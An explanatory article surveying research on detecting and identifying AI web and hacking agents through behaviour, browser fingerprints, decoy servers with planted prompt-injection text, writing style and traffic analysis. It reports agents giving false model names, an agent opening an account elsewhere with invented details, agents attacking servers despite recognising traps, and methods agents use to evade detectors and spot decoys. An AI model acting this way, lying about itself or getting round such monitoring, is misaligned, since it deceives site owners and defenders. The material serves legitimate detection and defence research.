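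Agents scrolled in jumps. Skyvern and Manus mostly jumped straight to the part they needed, while Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Comet and ChatGPT Agent moved down in several short bursts. Browser Use did both. Students took longer over each scroll than any agent except ChatGPT Agent, which scrolled for longer and further than the students did.

Mouse movement was among the strongest signs that a visitor was human. A student's pointer left a continuous, curving trail across the page. The agents produced a single movement event at the spot they were about to click, then pressed and released the button, so the pointer seemed to appear there from nowhere. (A person on a touchscreen may leave no trail either, so a site has to know what kind of device it is dealing with.)

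Detecting agents by their behaviour takes time. The classifier's score levelled off after about three minutes using behaviour alone, and after about one minute using both behaviour and browser features. Most agents finished their tasks within three minutes, so a site that relied only on behaviour would often reach its best judgement just as the agent was leaving.

The classifier's F1 on behaviour also fell, to between 0.63 and 0.80, when Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third. With browser features, it recovered to between 0.93 and 0.97. These figures cover every kind of mistake, including confusing one agent with another, so they don't show how often the classifier mistook a person for an agent.

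Xu and Li's experiment comes closer to answering that. They trained four classifiers on data from two shopping tasks and eight people, then tested them on a third task and four other people. All four classifiers labelled all 24 human visits correctly, and the only errors were between scripted bots and agents. But four people is a very small test group, and the three shopping tasks were more alike than Wang and colleagues' tasks were.

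### Why the two studies disagree about browser attributes

Fayolle and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.93 with browser attributes alone, while Wang and colleagues reached 0.82. The most likely reason is that they collected different attributes. Wang and colleagues relied on a widely used fingerprinting library, and their classifier mainly confused Atlas, Claude for Chrome and Browser Use with one another, the three agents whose fingerprints matched on the same Mac. Fayolle and colleagues added request headers, a long list of permissions and details of the browser window. Several of these depend on how a tool sets up its browser, so they can differ between two agents on one computer.

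Neither score is a good measure of how well people can be told from agents on the same kind of computer. Wang and colleagues' students used their own devices, so none of them shared a browser fingerprint with an agent, but the researchers warn that such overlap could easily occur in practice. Fayolle and colleagues used the same computers for people and local agents, but the screens seem to have differed. The most distinctive screen size was 2560 by 1440 pixels in the human visits and 1920 by 1080 in Claude for Chrome's visits, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell the monitors apart.

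### What behaviour gives away

Detectors trained to distinguish people from bots can mistake AI agents for people. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four such detectors and tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome. Three of the detectors each classified between 30% and 39% of the sessions as human, and the fourth classified them all as bots. When the researchers added a third category for agents and trained the detectors on examples of it, the detectors made no errors on agent sessions in any of 30 runs.

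The detectors could have learned to recognise the task rather than the agent, because the human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, while Claude filled in forms, read articles and logged in to sites. Choudhary and colleagues removed the features most closely tied to the task, such as typing speed, and still got perfect results for agents.

The study's detectors relied on evidence from Playwright, the automation program, which doesn't produce the stream of small events that a physical mouse does. They didn't need the pauses in which a model decides what to do next, which the researchers had expected to reveal agents. Because the bots were simulated, the study can't show whether its method would tell an agent from a fixed script run through the same program.

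Xu and Li found a median gap of 3.2 seconds between an agent's requests to the site, compared with 0.6 seconds for people and 0.4 for scripted bots. A site can measure this gap from its ordinary server log, without any script on the page. Xu and Li still considered the signal unreliable, because anyone who runs a bot can easily change its timing.

All of these agents behaved as designed, and most weren't trying to pass as human. But by November 2026, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues had built an agent to do so. They reported in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) that publicly released detectors classified its behaviour as human, although the timing between its actions still gave defenders some evidence to use.

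### FP-Agent and Cloudflare

Wang and colleagues also compared their classifier, FP-Agent, with the two AI bot controls that site owners can enable on Cloudflare's free plan. With both controls on, Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed all three tasks. FP-Agent recognised all seven. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it by its declared name rather than its behaviour.

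The comparison favours FP-Agent, which was trained on these seven agents on the same website. Cloudflare's free controls have to work on any site and mostly target crawlers and fetchers. The result is still useful to site owners, who might reasonably expect a switch labelled "Block AI Bots" to stop browsing agents.

Cloudflare has since moved closer to Wang and colleagues' approach. On July 13, 2026, it launched Precursor (Cloudflare, *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection*, 2026). Elmore and Wolters explain in *Introducing Precursor* that a script records pointer movement, keyboard activity and whether the page is visible, and sends the data to Cloudflare at regular intervals throughout a visit. Cloudflare then checks whether these signals are consistent with each other, for example whether keyboard events occur only when a text field is active. Both studies finished testing before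 the launch, so they don't show how well Precursor works against agents.

### Consent and privacy

A site can't know in advance which visitors are agents, so it has to record everyone's behaviour to find them. The people in the studies agreed to this. The students in Wang and colleagues' study knew what data the site would collect, could stop at any time and received course credit. The researchers hashed the students' IP addresses (replaced each with a scrambled code) and used a separate page, without the recording script, to log who had finished.

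Leaving out names doesn't make such data anonymous. The students' browsers produced 57 different fingerprints, although the most common one covered an eighth of the human data. The mouse features came from earlier work on verifying individual users by how they move a mouse. Wang and colleagues have published the full recordings, including the students', which lets others check the results but also lets anyone study how those students type and move the mouse.

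Honey sites can also record strangers. Wang and colleagues gave each visitor a page with a random ten-character address and returned an error for every other request, so passers-by never reached the script. Fayolle and colleagues left their sites open for four months to see what would visit. They used a random domain name and didn't advertise it, and they are confident that nearly all the uninvited visitors were bots. But a person who did find the site by chance had no opportunity to agree to being recorded. The researchers removed IP addresses before releasing the data.

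Agents can cause trouble on sites outside the experiment. In a few of Fayolle and colleagues' tests, an agent that couldn't get into a honey site went to other websites instead. Skyvern, for example, tried to open an account with the company behind the CAPTCHA, using invented details. The researchers were watching for this, were ready to stop a run, and found that no site was harmed.

Visitors have less say on commercial sites. Cloudflare inserts Precursor's script automatically once a site's owner turns the service on. Lee and Elmore counted 206 million evaluations in 24 hours, a few weeks after the launch. Elmore and Wolters write that the script records typing rhythm but not which keys someone presses, and that Cloudflare doesn't link the data to accounts or lasting profiles or show it to the site's owner. CyberInsider still expected privacy advocates to scrutinise the system. Visitors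 can't easily check Cloudflare's assurances, because the company deliberately makes the script hard to read and analyses the data on its own servers.

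## Testing suspected agents with decoy servers

Precursor, like the detectors before it, records whatever a visitor happens to do, which isn't always enough to tell a language model from a script. This kind of recording doesn't work on a server controlled by typed commands, because there is no mouse pointer to track and no web page to hold the recording code. Some researchers therefore run decoy servers, which are deliberately exposed machines that attract and record attackers, and test intruders by giving them something to react to.

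### Planted text and reply time

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes an early test of this kind, built at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. Reworr and Volkov started with Cowrie, an open-source decoy that accepts logins over SSH, a common way to control a remote server by typed commands. They planted instructions where an intruder would see them, such as in the login message and the output of common commands.

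Following the instructions required some understanding of ordinary language. A simple script runs a fixed list of commands, so it would ignore them. A language model might follow them, because models sometimes treat text they read during a task as part of their instructions. Security researchers call text that exploits this a prompt injection.

A person can read the text too, and might follow it out of curiosity. To rule people out, Reworr and Volkov measured how quickly the visitor replied. Agents that they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while a person needs several seconds to read, think and type. Speed alone wouldn't reveal a model, since most of the ordinary bots that attacked the server were just as fast. The method needs both signs:

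| Visitor | Acts on the planted text | Replies within 1.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Simple script | No | Usually |
| Person | Possibly | No |
| AI agent | Often | Usually |

The researchers also had a follow-up meant to get a visitor to reveal the instructions its operator had given it. In trials this worked less often than the first request, so they saved it for visitors that had already obeyed that request.

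### Eight agents in eight million attempts

Palisade ran decoys on ten IP addresses in various countries for about three months, up to January 2025. The researchers gave the decoys domain names that suggested sensitive systems and listed them on search engines that hackers use to find exposed machines. The decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and 8 potential AI agents (visitors that acted on the planted text), or about one per million attempts. Shortly before the final tally, the researchers had counted one visitor that also passed the timing test and seven that didn't.

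Reworr and Volkov describe two of the sessions in detail. In one, the visitor passed both tests by obeying the text and replying in a median of 1.7 seconds, right at the limit, though it never revealed its instructions. In the other, the visitor also obeyed but often left more than ten seconds between commands. The researchers thought this timing strongly suggested a person who went along with the text, though a slow agent could also have produced it. At least one of the eight was therefore probably not an agent.

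Mistakes like this matter a lot when agents are so rare. If one attempt in a million came from a person who played along, those people alone would produce about eight detections. The ratio also mixes units, comparing eight sessions with eight million attempts. One ordinary bot can make thousands of attempts, so AI agents could have been a larger share of the attackers than of the attempts.

Most of the other errors would make the count too low, so it is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate. An agent could read the text and ignore it, or recognise the decoy and leave. The researchers were looking for agents that act by themselves, so they didn't try to count people who had a chatbot write their attack scripts. They also watched only public SSH servers, which an attacker seeking a better-protected target has no reason to visit.

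The timing test may also be out of date, because it relies on models being faster than people. On Xu and Li's shopping site, agents were slower than people. Clicking through a shop is different from reading and answering a message, but an agent working at those shopping agents' usual pace would have failed the 1.7-second test.

### Agents that recognise the bait

By late 2026 planted text had become a poor way to get information from an agent. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried it again in *Say Shibboleth*, where agents running on five models attacked a decoy in the researchers' own laboratory. In 30 of the runs, the decoy contained planted text that told the agent to report which model it was. No agent gave its true name, but 27 responded with a blank, a placeholder or a false name that the text had supplied. Planted text could therefore still show that a language model was reading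 it, but not which model.

It also gave the decoy away. Every agent that met the planted text called it a prompt injection while the attack was under way. In 12 of the 21 runs that the researchers could judge, the agent went on to call the server a trap because of it. The agents kept attacking anyway, but they told their operator, and one suggested warning other agents about the server. (The researchers had to leave out 20 of the experiment's 60 runs because the agent had looked up the machine's name and found the word "trap" in it.)

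The newer decoys gather evidence from the steps an intruder must complete to get the credentials it wants, rather than from planted instructions. These steps look like an ordinary part of the service. One decoy won't open a session until the visitor enters the model it runs on. The agents gave their true model in 14 of 15 runs, and none treated the field as hostile during the attack. Other steps require the visitor to write short texts, whose style can point to a particular model.

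These decoys are better suited to identifying which model an agent uses than to detecting whether a visitor is an agent. Every visitor in the experiments was an AI agent, so Pasquini and colleagues have no false positive rate for people or scripts. Their classifier assigns each text to the most similar known model, and would do so even if a person wrote the text. A small deployment on the internet has recorded some real attacks, including one that the researchers attribute to DeepSeek-V4.1, a model they hadn't prepared for. They describe such findings as sparse and haven't published a new rate to compare with the earlier figure of one in a million.

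Any such rate would also depend on how many agents avoid decoys. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, found no explicit check for decoys in the attack frameworks they examined, but adding one may take little effort. According to Pasquini and colleagues, the Rouxii agent recognised 19% of open-source decoys without special instructions and 97% once its prompt listed the signs to look for. Palisade's server was itself a customised open-source decoy. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, had an agent use its suspicions to decide which servers to spend time on. An agent like that might never reach the planted text, so the decoy's owner would not count it.

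Defenders can make decoys more convincing in turn. *Honeyval* (2026) tested decoy websites that use a language model to write their replies to an intruder. The decoys mostly fooled the hacking agents and kept most of them engaged for longer than a decoy with fixed rules did. The study also measured how often the agents mistook a real application for a decoy, an error that would make an attacker miss real targets.

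### Decoys as a defence

A company protecting its own network may not need to know whether an intruder is a model. It can plant a fake password that no employee would use and raise an alarm when someone tries it. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) combines this kind of bait with ways to mislead agents about what is on a network or keep them busy. Most of its 15 techniques don't use prompt injection, so they could still work on a model that has learned to ignore planted instructions. The techniques protected all 11 machines tested, but these were practice machines from hacking exercises, and the attacking models are now old.

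Later tests also favour the defenders. Tracebit, a security company that sells decoys, tried nine techniques against seven models. *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) reports that they cut the success of attacks by 91% in the best case. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* also presents the traps as a way to buy time, since an intruder who touches a decoy alerts the defenders during the attack. *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) reports that research by two other security firms, Horizon3 and Ensign InfoSecurity, also found that AI models often fall for decoys.

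Some decoys are built to attack the agents that visit them. The security firm NebuSec built seven to target ARTEX, an open-source AI agent for penetration testing (breaking into systems to find their weaknesses) that criminals also use. David (2026), in *ARTEX Honeypots*, reports that in 41 of 44 laboratory runs, the decoys got NebuSec's own code to run inside the agent's container, the closed-off space it works in. Code running there could in principle collect much better evidence about an attacker than any server log. But Pasquini and colleagues regard this approach as a form of hacking back, and so think defenders generally can't use it.

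### How investigators recognise an AI-driven attack

AI-assisted attacks rose during the autumn of 2026. On September 22, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September.

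The agency's account draws on incidents that organisations reported, so part of the rise could come from companies getting better at recognising these attacks, for example after reading a warning about ARTEX. The agency says that current attack frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warns that this may change if later ones are built for stealth. The attacks that investigators recognise probably come disproportionately from attackers who haven't tried to hide their tools.

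Investigators rely partly on how the intruder behaves. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice of December 5, lists fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and the use of newly found credentials. ("Super intelligence" is the notice's term for what most people call AI.) None of these is conclusive, because scripts are also fast, and some conventional tools vary a failed request or try each password they find. A change that fits the specific error message would be better evidence, because a script can only respond to errors that its author foresaw.

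The tool's name can also help. The FBI says that ARTEX attacks may include the word "artex" in user agent strings and file names. ARTEX relies on an outside model to make its decisions, so genuine ARTEX traffic is AI-driven. But an attacker can change the name, and the FBI notice warns that some attackers add reassuring words such as "authorized" to their user agent strings. The name also doesn't show whether the person using the tool is a criminal or a security tester hired by the site's owner.

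The most direct evidence comes from the attackers' own machines. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (November 13, 2026) says that malicious actors have used ARTEX since at least August. Analysis of installations that attackers controlled showed that they mostly ran on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's. Researchers also found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. That figure is a count of installations, not attacks, and excludes any behind a firewall.

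In July 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran DeepSeek through a harness called Hermes Agent. The agent accidentally exposed the attacker's whole workspace, including the agent's session logs, to the internet by starting a file server in the wrong folder. In a session from May, the agent looked for known software flaws, searched for servers that had them, and moved on to other products when its attempts failed. Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the attacker after the initial task. That is good evidence that the agent chose these steps, though the recovered files may not include every instruction.

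The same files showed that the agent's attempts all failed, and that the attacker worked by hand with conventional tools to steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems. An investigator who knew only that this person used an AI agent might easily have called those break-ins AI-driven. A list of the installed software would also have been misleading, because Claude Code was on the server but its history held only ten entries, nearly all connection tests and checks of which model was running.

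The files showed less about the attacker's use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Unit 42 found signs that the attacker had used it in folders for developing attacks, but found no chat logs. OpenAI had other evidence, as it did with the intrusion at Hugging Face. It confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies and that, before Unit 42 shared its findings, it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign.

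## Working out which product or model is behind a visit

Unit 42 could name DeepSeek and Hermes Agent because the attacker had left the files open to the internet. Someone who sees only an agent's visits has to infer the product (what the operator installs or subscribes to) and the model inside it from the agent's behavior. A site owner needs to know the product to block an agent or complain to its maker. Identifying the model is more useful for learning which models attackers prefer or which weaknesses a particular agent is likely to have.

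### Naming the product

In a study released in June 2026 and since revised, Kang and colleagues tried to identify which product was behind a visit. They tested six agents. AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern all used the same model, while the agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ran on their makers' own models. Each agent went through the same seven pages 30 times with the same instructions. Some pages had small puzzles, such as a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel, or a confirmation that took up to three seconds to arrive. For comparison, thirty people visited the same pages, and three conventional crawlers made 30 visits each.

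The researchers divided what the site recorded into four groups of features. They trained a classifier on each group and on all four together, then tested it on runs that they had kept out of the training data:

| Features | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Request timing | Gaps between requests, time spent on a page | 0.857 |
| TLS | Encryption methods offered, and their order | 0.767 |
| HTTP headers | Declared browser, contradictions between headers | 0.820 |
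| Behaviour | Mouse movement, key presses, pages reached | 1.000 |
| All four | | 1.000 |

(The crawlers don't run scripts, so the last two rows leave them out.)

Behaviour alone gave perfect results, as did all four groups together. The other three groups were useful mainly at the start of a visit, before the script had recorded much behaviour. After three requests, the combined classifier's F1 was above 0.60, which is far better than guessing, but a site that blocked visitors on that basis would make many mistakes.

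Behaviour did so well partly because of how the researchers designed the pages. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the page with the slow confirmation in all 30 runs, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button that appeared under the pointer. The classifier could use this information, which an ordinary shop can't collect. It also had clues that might carry over to other sites. For example, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT entered text one key at a time, while Skyvern filled in the fields without pressing any keys. Even that difference may not be stable, since Skyvern typed some text in the tests where Wang and colleagues told seven products apart.

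### Traits that belong to the computer

Some features that separated the agents, such as the order in which they listed their encryption methods, had little to do with the agents themselves. AutoGen, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT nearly always put ChaCha20 first, while Browser Use and Skyvern put a version of AES first. Kang and colleagues explain that Chromium, the browser software the agents used, chooses the order according to whether the computer has special hardware for AES. The order therefore split the six agents by type of processor, and a site could not rely on it to recognise an agent such as Browser Use, which could change groups just by moving to another machine.

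Contradictory headers are better evidence of the agent's own software. Browsers send several headers, whose names begin with "Sec-Fetch", to describe the origin of each request. One gives the type of content requested, such as a page or an image, and another gives the relationship between the requested address and the page that led to it. An embedded image always loads from within a page, so an ordinary browser should not send headers that describe a request as an embedded image but indicate that no page led to it. Kang and colleagues found contradictions among these headers in 89% of Browser Use's requests and in none from the other five agents.

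One of their rules may be too strict. It counts a page load as impossible if the headers don't indicate a user action, but a page can also redirect a browser without a click, so the 89% could include some requests that a real browser might make. The difference between 89% and zero is still good evidence for the versions tested, although Browser Use's developers could remove it in an update.

Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had nearly identical headers and connection settings. When the classifier used either group of features alone, its F1 for Gemini was zero. Kang and colleagues suggest that the three may share infrastructure. A simpler possibility for Claude and Gemini is that the researchers ran both in the same browser, since both agents were tools from the companies' developer services, where the developer usually supplies the browser. ChatGPT Agent had a distinctive TLS fingerprint in Fayolle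 and colleagues' tests in early 2026, so either the product has changed since then or Kang and colleagues tested a different version.

Kang and colleagues checked whether the classifier was recognising computers. They removed features that can depend on the operating system, browser, device or network, and the scores fell only slightly, from 0.744 to 0.711 for TLS and from 0.790 to 0.741 for headers. But their list of removed features doesn't include the order of encryption methods, which they attribute to the host. The human visits have a similar problem. To protect their privacy, participants used one of the researchers' laptops, so the classifier's F1 of 0.966 for people on TLS features may partly reflect how well it recognised that laptop.

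### Naming coding agents from their writing

Researchers can also identify products from text. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) compared 33,580 pull requests by OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. A classifier identified the agent with an F1 score of 0.972.

Some of these agents credit themselves in their pull requests, though, which makes that score hard to interpret. Every Claude Code pull request in the dataset lists Claude as a co-author, because the dataset's creators used that credit to find them. A classifier could do well on Claude Code just by looking for signs of that credit. To test how well the writing itself identifies an agent, Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, removed the credits, the links to the tools and the agents' own names before training a new classifier. With text as the only input, the F1 for Claude Code was 0.446 without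 these markers and 0.717 with them. For Codex, the markers made almost no difference.

AgenTag's overall F1 was 0.957 with agents weighted by their number of pull requests, and 0.840 with all five weighted equally. Most of the gap comes from Codex, which wrote 65% of the pull requests and was among the easiest agents to recognise.

The code itself helped little in identifying the agent. On a more balanced sample, titles, descriptions and commit messages gave an F1 of 0.890, while the code alone gave 0.589. Adding code to the other evidence didn't improve the result. A person could spot some of the differences in writing. Copilot began 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan", and Codex kept nearly everything short. The first study had listed multiline commit messages as Codex's main trait, but AgenTag shows that such a list can mislead. A feature can help identify an agent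 because the agent scores low on it, and a credit at the end of a message adds lines that look like a writing habit.

### Naming the model

A product's maker can replace the model and keep everything else, so none of these methods necessarily shows which model is at work. To study the model separately, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, kept the harness the same. They ran 14 models through Midscene.js, an open-source harness that works from screenshots. They gave each model 1,050 tasks from four existing sets, two made up of questions to answer from Wikipedia and two of products to find on Amazon. The agents used the live sites, and the researchers' browser inserted a recording script of the kind a site owner could add.

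The script recorded a trace of each session, which is the sequence of the agent's actions and their timing. Lugoloobi and colleagues write it as

τ = {(sₜ, uₜ, Δtₜ)}

where sₜ is what the model sees at step t, uₜ is the action it takes and Δtₜ is the time between consecutive actions. Their classifier used only the actions and the timing. The time between one recorded event and the next is the inter-event interval. If an agent clicks at 0 seconds, scrolls at 4, clicks again at 5.5 and presses a key at 12, the intervals are 4, 1.5 and 6.5 seconds, with a mean of 4.

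The researchers calculated 41 numbers from each trace. Many describe the intervals between actions, including their mean, how much they vary and whether the agent slows down as the session goes on. Others describe the actions themselves, including how far down the page the agent scrolls, how widely its clicks are spread and how often it presses keys like Enter rather than letters. Timing was the most useful, because models differ in how long they take to choose an action and in how much that time varies.

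Results varied widely between models. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite had an F1 of 0.961 on one of the Wikipedia sets, while GLM-4.6V-Flash had 0.454 on one of the shopping sets. Guessing among the 14 models would score about 0.07. Lugoloobi and colleagues' headline figure of "up to 96%" refers to Seed-2.0-Lite's result, though their full results include a higher one, 0.974 for Qwen3.5-27B. The average over all 14 models, between 0.73 and 0.79 depending on the task set, is a better guide to what a site owner could expect under these conditions.

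The classifier also needs a fairly long visit. Its average F1 was 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, compared with 0.75 for complete sessions. An agent that opens one page and clicks a link would leave far too little data for the classifier to identify it.

Since timing mattered so much, the classifier might have learned to recognise servers rather than models. Nine of the models ran on the researchers' own hardware and the other five on outside services. To test this, the researchers ran three of the open models with two different serving programs. A classifier trained on one program scored 0.83 to 0.84 on the other, and 0.70 to 0.73 without timing information, while guessing among three models would score about 0.33. So the actions do carry information about the model. However, the researchers didn't vary the processors or their location, so a provider that moved a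 model to faster chips could still change its fingerprint.

The classifier also wasn't distinguishing models by ability alone. It identified Claude Opus 4.6, which answered 88% of the questions in one set correctly, with an F1 of 0.69, while it identified UI-TARS-1.5, a small model built to operate screens that answered 3% correctly, with an F1 of 0.90.

### The same model in a different harness

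Lugoloobi and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment with a second harness, Browser Use, which gives the model the page's text as well as screenshots. They tested six models on one Wikipedia set and one Amazon set, so guessing would score about 0.17. The table gives the average F1:

| Harness in the training data | Wikipedia, tested on Midscene.js | Wikipedia, tested on Browser Use | Amazon, tested on Midscene.js | Amazon, tested on Browser Use |
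|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midscene.js | 0.812 | 0.099 | 0.827 | 0.164 |
| Browser Use | 0.104 | 0.795 | 0.214 | 0.807 |
| Both | 0.750 | 0.777 | 0.808 | 0.738 |

A classifier trained to recognise models in one harness was close to useless on the same models in the other. The harness determines which actions are available and what information the model receives before choosing one, so a model's habits in Midscene.js may not appear in Browser Use. The classifier therefore recognises a pairing of model and harness. Training on data from both harnesses brought the F1 score back up to between 0.74 and 0.81.

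A site owner would therefore need labelled examples of each model in each harness that might visit. Retraining the classifier took about three seconds, but collecting the traces for the main experiment took about three days, and the models that ran on outside services cost $2,890. That is practical for popular harnesses, but a site owner couldn't collect examples from a private harness because they couldn't run it.

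The classifier also did worse when the task or site changed. When the researchers trained it on one Wikipedia set and tested it on the other, its F1 fell to between 0.41 and 0.50. When they trained it on one site and tested it on the other, using Wikipedia and Amazon, F1 fell below 0.30. Training on both sets from the same site brought F1 back to between 0.71 and 0.81. Site owners can collect varied examples on their own pages, so the drop between sites matters less to them than to a company that wants one classifier for the whole web.

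### Models that the classifier hasn't met

All the model scores so far come from closed-set tests, in which every model tested was also in the classifier's training data. A real site also gets visits from models released after the classifier was trained, and a closed-set classifier labels each of these as one of the models in its training data. In an open-set test, the classifier must also be able to label a model "unknown".

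Lugoloobi and colleagues ran such a test by leaving out one model at a time. They trained the classifier on the other 13, then checked whether it could tell the missing model's traces from new traces of the known ones. They measured this with the AUROC, which is the chance that the classifier rates a random trace from the unknown model as less familiar than a random trace from a known one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

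Most models scored above 0.60, and the highest score was GPT-5.4's 0.84 on one of the Wikipedia sets. Seed-2.0-Lite had been the easiest model to identify when the classifier was trained on it, but it scored 0.47, 0.38 and 0.46 on three of the four sets. A score of 0.38 means the classifier usually rated Seed-2.0-Lite's traces as more familiar than traces from models it had trained on.

The two results are compatible because the classifier needed examples of Seed-2.0-Lite to learn what set it apart from the other 13 models. Without them, Seed-2.0-Lite's traces apparently looked like good examples of some other model. A classifier with a high closed-set score can therefore still make confident mistakes about models it wasn't trained on. Lugoloobi and colleagues think that flagging a visitor as unknown is still useful, because it can prompt a site to collect more data. But at an AUROC of little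 more than 0.60, many of the flags would be wrong.

The problem is less severe for coding agents. Ghaleb reports an area of 0.84 under the same kind of curve for spotting pull requests from agents that weren't in AgenTag's training data. A maintainer can then add a new agent from ten labelled pull requests without retraining the whole system.

### Decoys that ask for the name

An observer who controls a service can avoid part of this problem by requiring visitors to name their model, which can identify even models that no classifier has been trained on. But the names given aren't always true. Pasquini and colleagues used decoys that request the model's name before opening a session. The agent declared a name more than once in 80% of runs and gave at least one false name in 32%. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 named six older models before naming itself.

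Most of the false names were placeholders or names of retired models, and 13 of the 15 models tested claimed at some point to be one old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pasquini and colleagues therefore listed the names that agents commonly borrow and accepted the first valid name that wasn't on the list. This identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% if they had accepted the first name given.

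If an agent gives no usable name, the system tries to identify the model from the style of the short texts that the decoys require, such as a change record. With both methods, it identified the right model among 15 candidates in 90% to 92% of runs. An operator can tell an agent to lie about its model. Pasquini and colleagues found that this made the declared names unreliable, but the writing was still informative.

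An agent's writing reveals much less about its harness than about its model, so researchers test how the harness behaves. One decoy leaves a request unanswered and records how long the client waits, which can reveal the harness's time limit for commands. Another test relies on the fact that some harnesses hide credentials from the model. Hermes Agent keeps the first six and last four characters of a key and removes the middle, while Claude Code and OpenCode leave keys whole. If a decoy provides a key and the visitor later tries to log in with a shortened version, its harness probably shortened it. In an experiment with four harnesses, such tests identified the right one in 92% of runs.

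These traits come from the harness itself, unlike the order of encryption methods, so they should stay the same when the harness runs on another computer. The method only suits services that can delay a visitor without annoying real customers, so it works for decoys but wouldn't work for a shop.

### What a network observer can identify

Someone on the network between a user and an AI service, such as an internet provider or the owner of a Wi-Fi network, can see the size, direction and timing of the encrypted packets but not the words inside them. Many services send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, so the timing and size of the packets partly depend on the model's speed and the length of its words.

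In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used traffic analysis to identify which of ten models had produced a response. They were correct 97.7% of the time in a closed-set test, and 92% of the time with 20 candidates. Rewording the prompts cut accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. The researchers ran open models on their own server, so commercial services that group or pad their packets may be harder to identify. They describe the result as a fingerprint of the whole serving system, since it reflects how the server sends text as well as which model wrote it.

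Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, applied a similar method to products. They identified which of 50 specialised agents was in use, with an F1 score of 0.866. These agents included the custom versions of ChatGPT that users build for particular tasks. They then used the set of agents a person favoured to guess that person's occupation from 12 broad categories. For 49 real users, the top three guesses included the right category 69.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

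### How identification can harm users

A website can also misuse knowledge of which model is visiting. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the model can choose a prompt injection that already works on it, instead of trying many and risking discovery. The attacker's page could record a visiting agent, identify its model and only then show it the harmful text. Anyone who checked the page with a different model would not see that text. Zychlinski's *A Whole New World* (2025) also warns that attackers could tailor attacks to a model's known weaknesses.

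Lugoloobi and colleagues also describe less noticeable harms. A site could give an expensive model confusing or repetitive pages that make it do more work, and the user would pay for the extra work. It could also refuse or mislead one company's models while treating other visitors normally. A user would have trouble noticing any of this, since the recording script doesn't interfere with the agent's task.

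These are predictions, because the experiments stopped once the classifier had identified the model. Like any other site owner, an attacker would need examples from the right harness and a visit of perhaps 100 events. A malicious page that an agent opens once and leaves wouldn't record that many events.

Users have few good defences so far. Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between an agent's actions, which made a classifier trained on normal traces perform much worse, but it largely recovered once they retrained it on delayed traces. They also told the agents to follow a fixed browsing procedure. In a test with four models, this lowered the classifier's F1 from 0.917 to 0.443, but retraining raised it to 0.955. A private harness might protect users better, since an attacker couldn't easily get labelled traces from it, though it would also protect someone running agents for fraud.

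## Why good test scores can fail on live traffic

In FP-Agent, Wang and colleagues distinguished seven browsing agents from people without a mistake, but agents made up 93% of their data (7,000 agent sessions and 546 human ones). On a live site, people usually far outnumber browsing agents, and that alone can make most of an accurate detector's alarms false.

Suppose a site has a million sessions, 1% of them from agents, and a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The detector flags 9,900 of the 10,000 agents. It also flags 1% of the 990,000 people, which is another 9,900. The table shows what the same detector would do with other shares of agents:

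| Share of sessions from agents | Agents flagged | People flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 920,700 | 700 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, a site that blocks everyone the detector flags turns away about ten people for each agent. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.011%, or one person in 9,000, for nine in ten flags to be right at that base rate.

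### What a perfect score proves

Wang and colleagues kept 20% of their sessions for testing, which would include about 109 human ones. FP-Agent labelled them all correctly, but its false positive rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting n human sessions right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians treat a value of p as plausible until this chance falls below 5%, so the highest plausible p comes from:

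(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. For 109 sessions, the limit is about 2.7%.

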